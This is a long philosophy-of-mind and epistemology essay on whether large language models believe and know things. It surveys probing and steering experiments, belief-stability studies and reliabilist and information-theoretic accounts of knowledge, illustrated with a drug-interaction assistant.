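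Murray Shanahan's later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), is also less restrictive about systems that can do more than write. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water. Systems that can look at images, retrieve web pages or run code are more like the creatures people developed the word "belief" to describe, so Shanahan thinks the need for caution in using the word gradually lessens.

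There is also evidence that a model's character is more than a collection of lines. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports an experiment on ten models. The training data consisted only of brief reactions that fitted one negative belief about oneself, such as being worthless or unlovable. On parts of a clinical questionnaire that the training had not covered, the models' answers moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards that belief. On a dispositional theory, we would expect a belief to spread to other answers in this way. But the experiment shows how easily training can give a model a different character, and it does not show that any model believed it was worthless.

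Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as responsiveness to evidence and use in inference. Human beliefs vary along these dimensions. People with Capgras delusion firmly maintain that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't integrate this with their other beliefs. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination.

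Stricter theories would still exclude language models. Shevlin discusses one that requires believers to feel bad when they meet contrary evidence, and beliefs to grow stronger over time if left alone. He replies that this may describe human belief but not belief in general, much as a theory of vertebrate eyes can fail to cover insect eyes.

### Whose belief it would be

A representationalist would attribute the belief to whatever contains the right internal state. If the weights store information about the two drugs, that is a reason to attribute the belief to the model. But Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence, and a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the temporary internal states in a conversation do change when a user supplies new evidence. If they are right, the conversation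 can have beliefs even if the weights contain only fixed representations. The conversation is also the better candidate if the assistant looked up the drug interaction.

Dispositionalists and interpretationists attribute beliefs to whatever behaves consistently enough. By this standard, the model believes that Paris is the capital of France, because it gives the same answer in nearly every conversation. But if a user asks it to play a quack who denies a drug interaction, the denial belongs to a character in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman do not think beliefs and desires predict a model's behaviour well enough across conversations. Smolin and Wilder let models reason about a case, then split the conversation into branches and inferred the degree of belief separately in each. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so a conversation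 can have a belief that the underlying model lacks.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character is the believer, since the character is what users take themselves to be talking to. The paper takes no position on whether characters are conscious. If belief requires consciousness, characters can have beliefs only if they are conscious.

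In the drug example, the pharmacist's conversation could hold the belief on most of these theories, whereas the model is a good candidate only if it behaves similarly across conversations. The conversation can hold the belief even though the belief's reliability depends on the whole system, just as the reliability of a person's belief about a road sign depends partly on their glasses. One answer is not enough to show whether a conversation holds the belief, so the testers would have to continue each trial, for instance by asking for the patient's schedule or objecting without giving a reason.

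## Tests for belief in language models

Follow-up questions show what a system is disposed to say and do. If a belief is an internal state, researchers can also look for it directly, because they can read and alter every number inside a language model. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activations.

### How a probe works

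A language model processes text in successive layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that the model computes from that token and the ones before it. To build a truth probe, researchers take four steps:

1. They collect statements whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They run each statement through the model and record an activation, often the one at the last token, where the model can draw on the whole statement.
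3. They fit a classifier that takes the activation and predicts whether the statement is true.
4. They test the classifier on statements that they held back.

The simplest classifiers are linear:

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting sets w and b but leaves the language model unchanged. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies in that direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true. The probe receives only the activation, not the statement. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) compare this to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes the claim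 they are considering.

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information that separates the true statements in the test from the false ones. This does not show belief, because the information may be about something other than truth. Researchers need settled, unambiguous statements, and the true ones among these are usually also widely accepted and easy to verify online, so a probe could be detecting any of these properties. The model may also not use the information. A doctor can tell from pale skin that a patient is anaemic, but the paleness does not affect what the patient says.

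Early probes failed in this way. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on statements labelled true or false, but included no negated statements. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences, so the probes were not detecting truth.

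Levinstein and Herrmann also examined a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that uses no truth labels. It looks for a direction along which the readings for a statement and its negation are consistent, as probabilities should be. This method also failed when sentences with negations were reworded. They argue that it failed because too many properties are consistent in this way, including being true in some merely possible world.

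### Four criteria for a belief-like state

These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to propose four criteria. An internal state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does, the more useful it is to treat the state as a belief:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads from the state is mostly true, on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent and do not change with wording. If "the drugs interact" gets 90%, "the drugs do not interact" should get about 10%.
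- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way a believer relies on a belief, to determine its output.

A state can meet one criterion and fail another. The state that Azaria and Mitchell's probes read was accurate on their statements but incoherent once negations were included. A state that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be coherent but would be inaccurate about London. A model might represent truth accurately and coherently but not uniformly, using one direction for drugs and another for cities. A state could also meet the first three criteria but fail on use, if no later step of the computation depended on it.

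Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy a requirement for belief, even though beliefs can be false. They argue that true beliefs would help explain a model's success, and that an interpreter has to begin by assuming some beliefs are true. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language first assumes that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that accuracy would be a poor test for a model trained on systematically false text.

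Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief. If a pharmacist's brain stored facts about drugs and facts about cities in different ways, she would still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a state useful to the people studying it. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently in different domains would in some sense have beliefs.

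To test for use, researchers change the activation and watch what happens to the output. This is called steering, and a common form of it adds a multiple of some direction v while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

If shifting a model's activation for "Paris is in France" along a direction associated with falsehood makes the model answer "False", it was probably relying on something along that direction. Changing one answer is still weak evidence of belief, because beliefs affect much more than direct answers, and liars rely on their true beliefs as much as honest speakers do.

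In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used linear probes to test all four criteria. They probed the residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, and individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training probes on diverse data produced directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Attention heads gave the most encouraging results, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, which defines belief by the role it plays.

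### Whether a model's choices fit one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from 16 answers about the same case. Their experiment tests coherence and use without looking inside the model. Besides kidney disease screening, it covered Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, and forecasts of which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

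Twelve of the 16 requests put equivalent decisions in three different ways. In the kidney cases, some told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least some threshold t. Others said that missing a case was r times as bad as screening a healthy patient, and others offered a bet that paid r points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, accepting the bet is worth rp − (1 − p) points on average, so it pays when

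p ≥ 1/(r + 1)

For example, if r = 4, a coherent decision-maker who cares only about the average result should accept the bet and recommend screening when p is at least 20%.

Weaker models often applied different thresholds to equivalent decisions. For example, many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice described in another way. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to the instructed ones. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability was a good measure of belief, with over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two hidden numbers instead of one, but this did not predict the answers any better.

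This is good evidence that capable models act on something like a degree of belief, but it provides little evidence on whether a model's beliefs are consistent with one another. In a game of Werewolf with two werewolves still in play, a coherent player's probabilities that each player is a werewolf must add up to 2. Models in the experiment answered questions about one target player at a time, so a model could do well even if its probabilities added up to 3.

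In Smolin and Wilder's branched conversations with two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a case came from differences in the reasoning it had produced. The rest occurred among answers that followed identical reasoning.

### Whether judgements survive a change of context

People don't normally stop believing that Surat is in India after reading a list of made-up place names. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tests whether language models do. The researchers asked 21 open models, ranging from about 3 to 73 billion weights, whether statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then asked again with 100 other statements before the question. Some of these were about things from well-known fiction, such as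 Bikini Bottom, and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

The models withdrew many correct judgements. After statements with invented names, the median model stopped accepting 51% to 53% of the true city statements it had accepted before. After statements from fiction, the figure was 17% to 27%. For word meanings, the figures were 49% to 67% after invented names and 29% to 34% after fiction. The difference was smaller for medical treatments.

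These results cast serious doubt on the idea that the models firmly believed the statements, but they may overstate how many beliefs changed. A switch from "true" to "neither true nor false" counted as a withdrawal, and a model that has just read 100 sentences about places that don't exist might reasonably assume the next question is about an imaginary world. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and are far weaker than the best current ones.

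Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the test with probes, in which the median withdrawal rate for true statements stayed below 8% in every subject. For this version, the researchers retrained the probe with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true, rather than having the models read those statements before the one under test. The low rates show that this relabelling pushes few true statements to the wrong side of the probe's boundary. They are not evidence that the models kept their beliefs internally while changing their answers, because the probe version did not examine the internal state of a model that had just read 100 invented statements.

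A second study looks at how a belief fits with a model's other beliefs. A model might give "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" the same high probability, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a belief P as

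γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over the other statements in the same subject that the model does not disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability among the statements that the model counts as believing. A belief with a stability of 1 stays above t whichever x is given. The researchers estimated Pr(P | x) by probing the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P."

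Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medical treatments. The medical figure means that about 29% of the other statements pushed a belief below the threshold. This is surprising because most facts about one drug have no bearing on what another drug treats. Some of this instability may come from applying the probe to very odd sentences. A different way of estimating the probabilities gave scores much closer to 1 but ranked the beliefs similarly, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

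No more than 0.21% of the pairs of statements had exactly coherent probabilities in any combination of model and subject. Most were close to coherent, however, and the typical correction needed was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for word meanings. This fits Mendozza and Søgaard's finding of moderate coherence.

Stability was also somewhat related to behaviour. The researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model about each, and then challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence intervals included zero in 24 of the 36, so the effect is uncertain in most of them.

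### Truth or likely answers

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that probes for concepts such as correctness track how likely the model is to give an answer. A model can word the same answer in many ways, so they add up the probabilities of all the continuations y that give answer a to a question q:

m(a) = Σ P(y | q)

The answer a model rates most likely is usually also the correct one, so it is hard to tell whether a probe is detecting correctness or likelihood. Yu and colleagues separated the two by training probes to pick out correct answers, using accurate labels, under two conditions. The model rated the correct answer more likely than the wrong one in every training pair in the first condition, and less likely in every pair in the second. They then tested both sets of probes on the same new questions, against a baseline that ranked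 answers by the average log-probability of their tokens. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes from the first condition beat the baseline and probes from the second fell below it.

Another set of probes was trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model assigned the higher probability. On a four-option science test, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still gave its highest score to the correct answer on 78% of questions, compared with 50% for the baseline and 25% for guessing. Steering also depended on the model's existing preference. A direction built from the difference between correct and wrong answers gave the larger boost to whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong.

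If Yu and colleagues are right, several of the results above need reinterpreting. A direction that represents likely answers could explain why Mendozza and Søgaard's probes were accurate, why their steering worked and why the direction held across subjects. The stability scores might measure the probability the model assigns to a statement in different contexts. Smolin and Wilder's results are unaffected, because they come from the models' answers alone. The judgements that models withdrew when prompted are also unaffected. Yu and colleagues tested four fairly small models, mostly with fixed lists of answers, so their account may not apply to every probe.

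Their argument weakens the claim that probes detect truth more than the claim that they detect belief. When a model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer, the natural explanation is that its belief, if it has one, is false. A probe that detected the model's beliefs should then favour the wrong answer too. To distinguish belief from likelihood, researchers need cases in which a model is likely to say something it does not believe, such as when it plays a character.

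*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to such cases, including falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. The direction that separated an era's beliefs from claims that were false for that era was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that the truth probe was not just detecting whether the character would endorse a claim. The paper acknowledges that the probes may still track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

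### What the tests show about the drug answer

The experiments give good reason to think that a capable assistant has something like a degree of belief about a case described to it. The evidence is weaker for facts it has to recall, especially obscure ones. Dies, Maynard and colleagues looked for patterns in the judgements that models withdrew. In 15 of the 21 models, these included rare or obscure concepts, and in 10 they included medical claims that depend on some qualification. A claim about an interaction involving a rarely prescribed drug could easily fall into both groups.

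The assistant answered correctly in 196 of 200 trials, which shows that rewording rarely changes its answer. This consistency is one part of coherence. The trials do not establish whether it would give the same answer after reading 100 statements about invented drugs, or whether the probability it reports would match its decisions about when to warn a patient.

The four wrong answers might reflect false beliefs or slips in the random choice of tokens. If the assistant reasons before it answers, the testers can find out by keeping the reasoning from each of the four conversations and generating the final answer again many times. If the new answers are nearly always wrong, the assistant had probably settled on a false belief in that conversation. If they are nearly always right, the original error was probably a slip.

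A probe that classified the interaction as true would add little, because the 200 trials already show that this is the assistant's likely answer. The testers would learn more by asking the assistant to play a quack who denies the interaction. If the probe still classified the interaction as true during the denial, it would be detecting something other than what the assistant was about to say. The testers could then steer the internal state it detected towards falsehood in an ordinary conversation and ask for the patient's weekly schedule. If the warning disappeared from the schedule as well as from the direct answer, the state would be playing much of the role of a belief.

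## Accounts on which a machine knows without believing

Most epistemologists hold that nobody can know something without believing it, so if the assistant failed every test for belief, they would conclude that it does not know the drugs interact. A minority disagree. Ambardekar, in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, distinguishes two ways to argue for their view. One is to describe a person who knows something without believing it, and the other is to defend a theory of knowledge or belief that allows this.

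### The unconfident examinee

Colin Radford gave the best-known example of knowledge without belief in 1966. Jean, a French Canadian, sincerely insists that he knows no English history. When someone quizzes him, he needs prompting but gets several dates from it right. He thinks he is guessing, but he once learned these dates and has forgotten that he did. Radford concluded that Jean knows the dates without believing his own answers.

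Rose and Schaffer (2012) discuss a later version in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*. Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. When she reaches the question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", which she takes to be a guess. In *Knowing Without Believing*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) offer five cases in which a person plausibly knows something without clearly believing it, and survey evidence that other people share this reaction.

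Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate does believe Elizabeth died in 1603. The belief is in her memory, but panic stops her from bringing it to mind. When they worded their survey to ask about this dispositional kind of belief, people's answers fitted the orthodox view. The reply is convincing in Kate's case, since her memory explains why she wrote 1603 and not some other year.

A language model that answers correctly but adds that it is only guessing resembles Kate. But even if Radford is right, his example does not show that something with no beliefs at all can know things, because Jean and Kate have many other beliefs and presumably believed the dates when they learned them.

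### Thermometers and signals

The philosopher David M. Armstrong compared knowers with thermometers in his 1973 book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*. When a good thermometer reads 20 degrees, the temperature must be 20 degrees, because laws of nature connect the two. Armstrong thought a belief can be knowledge if a similar connection guarantees its truth, even if the believer cannot explain the connection.

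He considered a simpler theory, on which a belief is knowledge if the fact itself causes it. He objected by imagining a man so deranged that almost any strong stimulus makes him believe there is a certain sound nearby. One day the stimulus happens to be that sound. The fact causes the belief, but the man does not know the sound is there, because almost any other strong stimulus would have caused the same belief.

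Armstrong's comparison with thermometers concerns only how a belief is connected to the facts. He kept belief as a condition on knowledge, and one of his chapters is titled "Knowledge entails true belief".

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with information instead. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines a signal r as carrying the information that s is F if and only if

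P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if, given its reading, the probability of fuel is 1. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at 22 degrees, because it would have given the same reading if the other room had been colder.

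Dretske requires a probability of 1 partly because he thinks information should be preserved when it is combined or copied. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry two pieces of information with probabilities of 0.91 each but fail to carry both together, since the probability that both are true could be as low as 0.82. The probability could similarly fall below the threshold over a chain of slightly imperfect copies. Dretske also thinks any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and too weak for knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know that a ball drawn from it is red just from knowing the mixture. Suppes calls the requirement of probability 1 a mistake in his reply, *Probability and information*.

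Dretske holds that perceptual knowledge is belief caused by information, so a thermometer, which carries information but has no beliefs, knows nothing. He argues that a computer that only passed information along would not recognise anything either. To recognise the letter A, a system must respond in the same way to As of every size and colour, and discard the rest of what its sensors provide. In his view, a belief is an internal structure that has acquired, through learning, the function of carrying one kind of information. A language model comes much closer to this than a thermometer does, because it has learned to give the same answer to a question worded in many different ways.

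### The definition used in computer science

Computer scientists went further and left belief out. On the usual view at the time, a machine that knew a fact had to store a sentence stating it, or be able to derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, instead defines a machine's knowledge by how its state is related to the state of its environment. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, used this definition to design machines that provably know particular facts without needing to store any sentences.

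Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, give the definition in a general form, which they also used in a 1995 textbook with Yoram Moses. A complete description of a situation specifies the state of the environment and the internal state of each machine. Then:

A machine knows p in situation s if and only if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine has the same internal state as in s.

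Suppose a lift's controller can be in its "open the doors" state only when the lift is level with a floor. On this account, whenever the controller is in that state, it knows that the lift is level. It need not represent this fact or be able to report it. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external, because designers use it to reason about a machine, and the machine cannot use it to answer questions.

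A machine can know only truths on this definition, because the actual situation is one of those in which it has its present state. More strangely, a machine that does not know something always knows that it doesn't, whereas people are often unaware of what they don't know. What the machine knows depends only on its internal state, so it has the same gaps in its knowledge in every situation in which it has that state.

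### A robot with an imprecise sensor

A standard example from the 1995 textbook concerns a robot on a line of numbered positions. The robot starts at 0, and at each moment the environment either leaves it where it is or pushes it one step to the right. It should stop in the goal, which covers positions 2, 3 and 4. Its position sensor can be wrong by at most 1. *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2025) also uses this example.

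Suppose for now that the robot's internal state is just its current sensor reading. If the sensor reads 3, the robot must be at 2, 3 or 4. All three positions are in the goal, so the robot knows it is in the goal. If the sensor reads 2, the robot could be at 1, 2 or 3. Position 1 is outside the goal, so the robot does not know it is in the goal, even if it is at 2.

A reading of 4 is more complicated. van der Meyden, in *Knowledge-Based Programs*, shows that what it tells the robot depends on the robot's program:

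| Reading | Possible positions if the robot never stops | Possible positions if it stops at any reading of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

At position 4, the sensor must read 3, 4 or 5. A robot that stops at any of these readings therefore never gets past 4, so it knows it is in the goal when its sensor reads 4 or 5. A robot that never stops could not know this from the same reading of the same sensor.

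What the robot knows also depends on what it remembers. *Theory Robot*, a computer-checked treatment of the example, compares a robot that remembers all its readings with one that has only the current reading and the time. Suppose the sensor reads 3 and, a moment later, 2. The first reading means that the robot was at 2 or beyond, and since it never moves left, it still is. The second means that it is at 3 or below. A robot that remembers both readings therefore knows that it is at 2 or 3, and so in the goal. A robot with only the second reading can't rule out that it is at 1.

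### What the definition costs

The robot example shows that whether a machine knows something depends on which situations its designer counts as possible. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* states that what a process knows at one point depends in general on "what other points are possible". For a robot on a line, the program and the rules of movement determine the possibilities. A machine in a hospital or on a public road has no such set of rules, so two designers could list different possibilities and disagree about what the same machine knows.

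A single possible failure can also rule out knowledge. Suppose the sensor has a one-in-a-billion chance of sticking at 3 while the robot is still at 0. The robot could then be at 0 when the sensor reads 3, so that reading no longer lets it know it is in the goal, even when the sensor is working. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) accepts that the definition is useful for proving things about machines but finds it problematic as a model of human operators. If it applied to people, hardly anyone would know anything about the world, because almost any evidence could in principle be misleading.

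The definition makes knowledge too easy in other respects. If p is true in every situation that shares the machine's state, so is everything that follows logically from p, and the machine therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows. A computer that has stored the product of two very large primes knows both primes, even if finding them would take it centuries. Every machine also knows every truth of mathematics, since these are true in all situations. These results are acceptable if "knows p" means that the machine's state guarantees that p is true, but the definition is a poor account of what the machine can tell anyone.

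### Counting only close cases

A designer could handle rare failures with probabilities. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) studies facts in probabilistic systems, where a designer can ask how likely a fact is given a machine's state. But if a high probability were enough for knowledge, Dretske's problem with combining information would return, since a machine could know each of a hundred facts without knowing that all hundred are true.

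Dretske keeps the requirement of probability 1 but ignores some possible failures, such as a weakened spring in a measuring instrument or interference by a prankster. When engineers work out what the instrument's readings show, they treat such conditions as fixed and the probability of failure as 0. Dretske admits that the choice of which conditions to fix is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic, but thinks the same is true of ordinary talk about knowledge. Other possibilities are too relevant to ignore. Someone who sees Jimmy come through the door does not know that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home so early.

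*The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates Dretske's account from probabilities into the logic of possible situations. We can make a similar change to the computer scientists' definition by restricting it to close cases, the situations that could easily have come about:

A machine knows p if and only if p is true in every close case in which the machine has the same internal state.

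This is nearly the safety condition, which requires that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. The new definition differs mainly in that it does not mention belief and holds the machine's internal state fixed, whereas a belief can be formed in the same way from a somewhat different state.

Suppose the robot's sensor sticks only in a hard frost. In a heated warehouse, no close case includes a frost, so when the sensor reads 3, the robot knows that it is in the goal. Outdoors on a freezing night, the robot doesn't know this even if the sensor reads 3. Its internal state can be identical in the two places, so that state alone no longer determines what the robot knows. The robot may also fail to know something without knowing that it fails, which makes it more like a person. Under this definition, the robot still knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and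 the designer now has to decide which cases are close.

### Being in a position to know

Recent work on AI honesty uses a related definition. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly when its developers cannot check the facts themselves. They define an agent as being in a position to know the value of a variable Y if, for every observation o that has a positive probability, there is a single value y such that

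P(Y = y | o) = 1

The probabilities are objective and may differ from the agent's own estimates. The definition is stricter than Dretske's in one way, because it covers all the agent's possible observations at once. If the robot can observe only its current reading, then by this definition it is never in a position to know whether it is in the goal. This holds even when the reading is 3, because a reading of 2 would have left the question open.

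Friedl and colleagues illustrate the definition with two football referees. The first relies on linesmen who are right about offside 99% of the time, so he is not in a position to know whether a player is offside, however sensibly he uses their reports. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes, so he ignores an accurate report and makes the wrong call. He is in a position to know but does not know, because he believes the opposite of what they reported.

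This definition describes the information available to an agent. Friedl and colleagues still include the agent's beliefs, but represent them separately, as a model of how the world works. They prove that, in almost all environments that meet certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will always correctly guess anything it is in a position to know.

### What the definitions imply for the drug answer

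To apply the computer scientists' definition to the drug assistant, we first have to decide what its internal state includes. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) suggests, as a rule of thumb, including the local information an agent may use to decide what to do. For the assistant, this means the weights, the prompt with any search results, and the stored results of its processing so far.

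It is harder to say which situations are possible. Whether two drugs interact depends on chemistry and the human body, so if we count only situations in which chemistry and the body work as they actually do, the drugs interact in all of them. The assistant then knows that they interact, but by the same reasoning the thermostat on the pharmacy wall knows it too.

For a more useful verdict, we have to include situations in which the drugs do not interact. For example, the first report of an interaction might have been a mistake that later articles copied. The assistant's training text and internal state could then have been the same. If every such situation counts, the assistant does not know that the drugs interact. If only situations that could easily have occurred count, the verdict depends on the medical evidence. The assistant knows if several independent studies have found the interaction,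 since they could not easily all have been wrong, but it probably doesn't know if all the articles go back to one doubtful case report.

The four wrong answers in 200 trials have little bearing on this, because the definition concerns what the assistant's state guarantees, not what it says. If its state guaranteed that the drugs interact but random token sampling produced "no", the assistant would count as knowing about the interaction while denying it. That could interest an engineer trying to get better answers from the model, but the pharmacist can rely only on the answer.

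We can instead treat the answer as one of Dretske's signals. Suppose all 500 questions about rarely prescribed drugs asked whether two drugs interact. The assistant's 100 errors give it an overall accuracy of 80% whether they were missed interactions or false alarms, but the type of error affects what information a "yes" carries. If all 100 were missed interactions, every "yes" in the test was correct, and a "yes" may well carry the information that the drugs interact. If some were false alarms, the probability of an interaction given a "yes" is below 1, and a "yes" does not carry that information unless there is a good reason to set those errors aside.

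## Reliability: how often the process yields the truth

A signal in Dretske's sense must be right with probability 1. The reliability condition is much weaker, because a process can meet it and still produce some false beliefs. The standard version, known as process reliabilism, comes from Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which argues that whether people count a belief as justified depends on what caused it. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often cause false beliefs, whereas sight, memory and good reasoning mostly cause true ones.

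Good evidence does not justify a belief if it plays no part in causing that belief. Suppose a pharmacist has read that one drug slows the breakdown of another, which implies that the two interact. If she believes that they interact only because she dislikes the company that makes one of them, her belief is unjustified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) presents Goldman's theory as two main rules:

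- If a reliable process produces a belief, the belief is justified.
- If someone infers a belief from other beliefs, it is justified provided that those beliefs are justified and the inference is conditionally reliable, which means that it mostly leads to true beliefs when it starts from true ones.

Inference needs its own rule because even flawless reasoning can lead to false conclusions if it starts from false premises.

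Goldman's rules are about justification, and a justified belief can be false. In a note published in 1931, after his death, Frank Ramsey had already proposed that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and reliably formed. Others have since made reliability a condition on knowledge too. Reliability has no exact threshold, but well over half of the beliefs a process produces must be true.

If the drug assistant answers from its weights alone, the first rule applies. The verdict may then depend on whether we judge it by its 97% accuracy on all drug questions or its 80% on rarely prescribed drugs.

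If the assistant searches the web first, the second rule applies. It reads that the drugs interact, takes the page to be accurate, and concludes that they do. Its inference is conditionally reliable if it reports pages faithfully nearly every time, but its answer is justified only if it is also justified in taking this page to be accurate. An assistant that trusts whatever page comes up first does not meet that condition, even when the page is right.

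Sanford Goldberg argues that when people believe something on another person's word, their justification depends partly on how reliably that person formed the belief. An answer from the weights also relies on other people's words, because the model learned from articles and labels that people wrote. If Goldberg's view extends to machines, the process that produced the answer includes the work of whoever first reported the interaction. A careless report could leave the answer unjustified, however well the model learned it.

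### Evidence that the believer ignores

A reliably formed belief can lose its justification. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) gives the example of Dina, who sees a sculpture that looks red and believes that it is red. A museum employee then tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lights. The employee is wrong and Dina's eyesight is good, so a reliable process produced her belief. But if she ignores what the employee said, her belief is no longer justified.

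Goldman therefore added that a belief loses its justification if the believer could also have used another reliable process that would have led them to give up the belief. Dina, for example, could have believed the staff member. Goldman did not want to require people to keep gathering new evidence, so he limited these other processes to such things as recalling evidence they already have and working out what it implies.

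Suppose the assistant's search returns a page from a generally accurate source that wrongly says the two drugs don't interact. If the assistant ignores the page and gives the correct answer from its weights, the answer is unjustified under Goldman's clause. An assistant that never ran the search doesn't violate the clause, because searching gathers new evidence. Reasoning for longer before answering uses only what the model already has, so it probably counts as an available method. The testers could check whether the assistant still gives the same answer after reasoning for longer.

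Beddor argues that the clause is too strict. Harry sees a tree in good light. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a sceptic in 1975, would advise him to believe, and he respects Unger enough to follow that advice. If Harry considered what Unger would advise, he would stop believing that there is a tree. But he has no reason to consider it, so his belief is surely justified. Chatbots make this problem more pressing. A chatbot can predict a sceptic's objection to almost anything it says, and if it gives way to objections easily, hardly any of its beliefs would be justified under the clause.

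Goldman's account would be circular if the clause instead covered only the methods that a believer should have used. "Should" here means something like "would need to use in order to be justified", and justification is what Goldman set out to explain.

### When the conditions of use change

The figure of 97% comes from a test, and the pharmacist needs to know how often the assistant is right in use. Statistics provides a guarantee under ideal conditions. If the testers draw N questions independently and at random from the questions that users will ask, then

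P(|test score − true accuracy| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nδ²)

With 10,000 questions, the chance that the score is off by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. With 500 questions, the formula doesn't guarantee that the score is within two points, but the formula is conservative and the score may well be that close.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain why such guarantees often fail in practice. Developers who use the test questions to choose or improve a model will get a flattering score. This is hard to avoid when a model has trained on much of the internet, which may include the test. The users' questions may also differ from the testers'. Grote and colleagues describe four ways in which a model can become less accurate after testing:

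- The world changes. As the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many of its early symptoms became less useful for predicting who had it.
- Using the model changes what it predicts. A forecast of infections can lead a government to impose a lockdown, which then makes the forecast wrong.
- The model has learned a shortcut. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, which works only while the wolves are in snow.
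- Someone manipulates the input. Changes to an image that people can't see can cause gross errors.

All four could affect the drug assistant. For example, it may have learned to answer "yes" whenever a question sounds worried, which would work well if the testers' worried questions were mostly about drugs that do interact.

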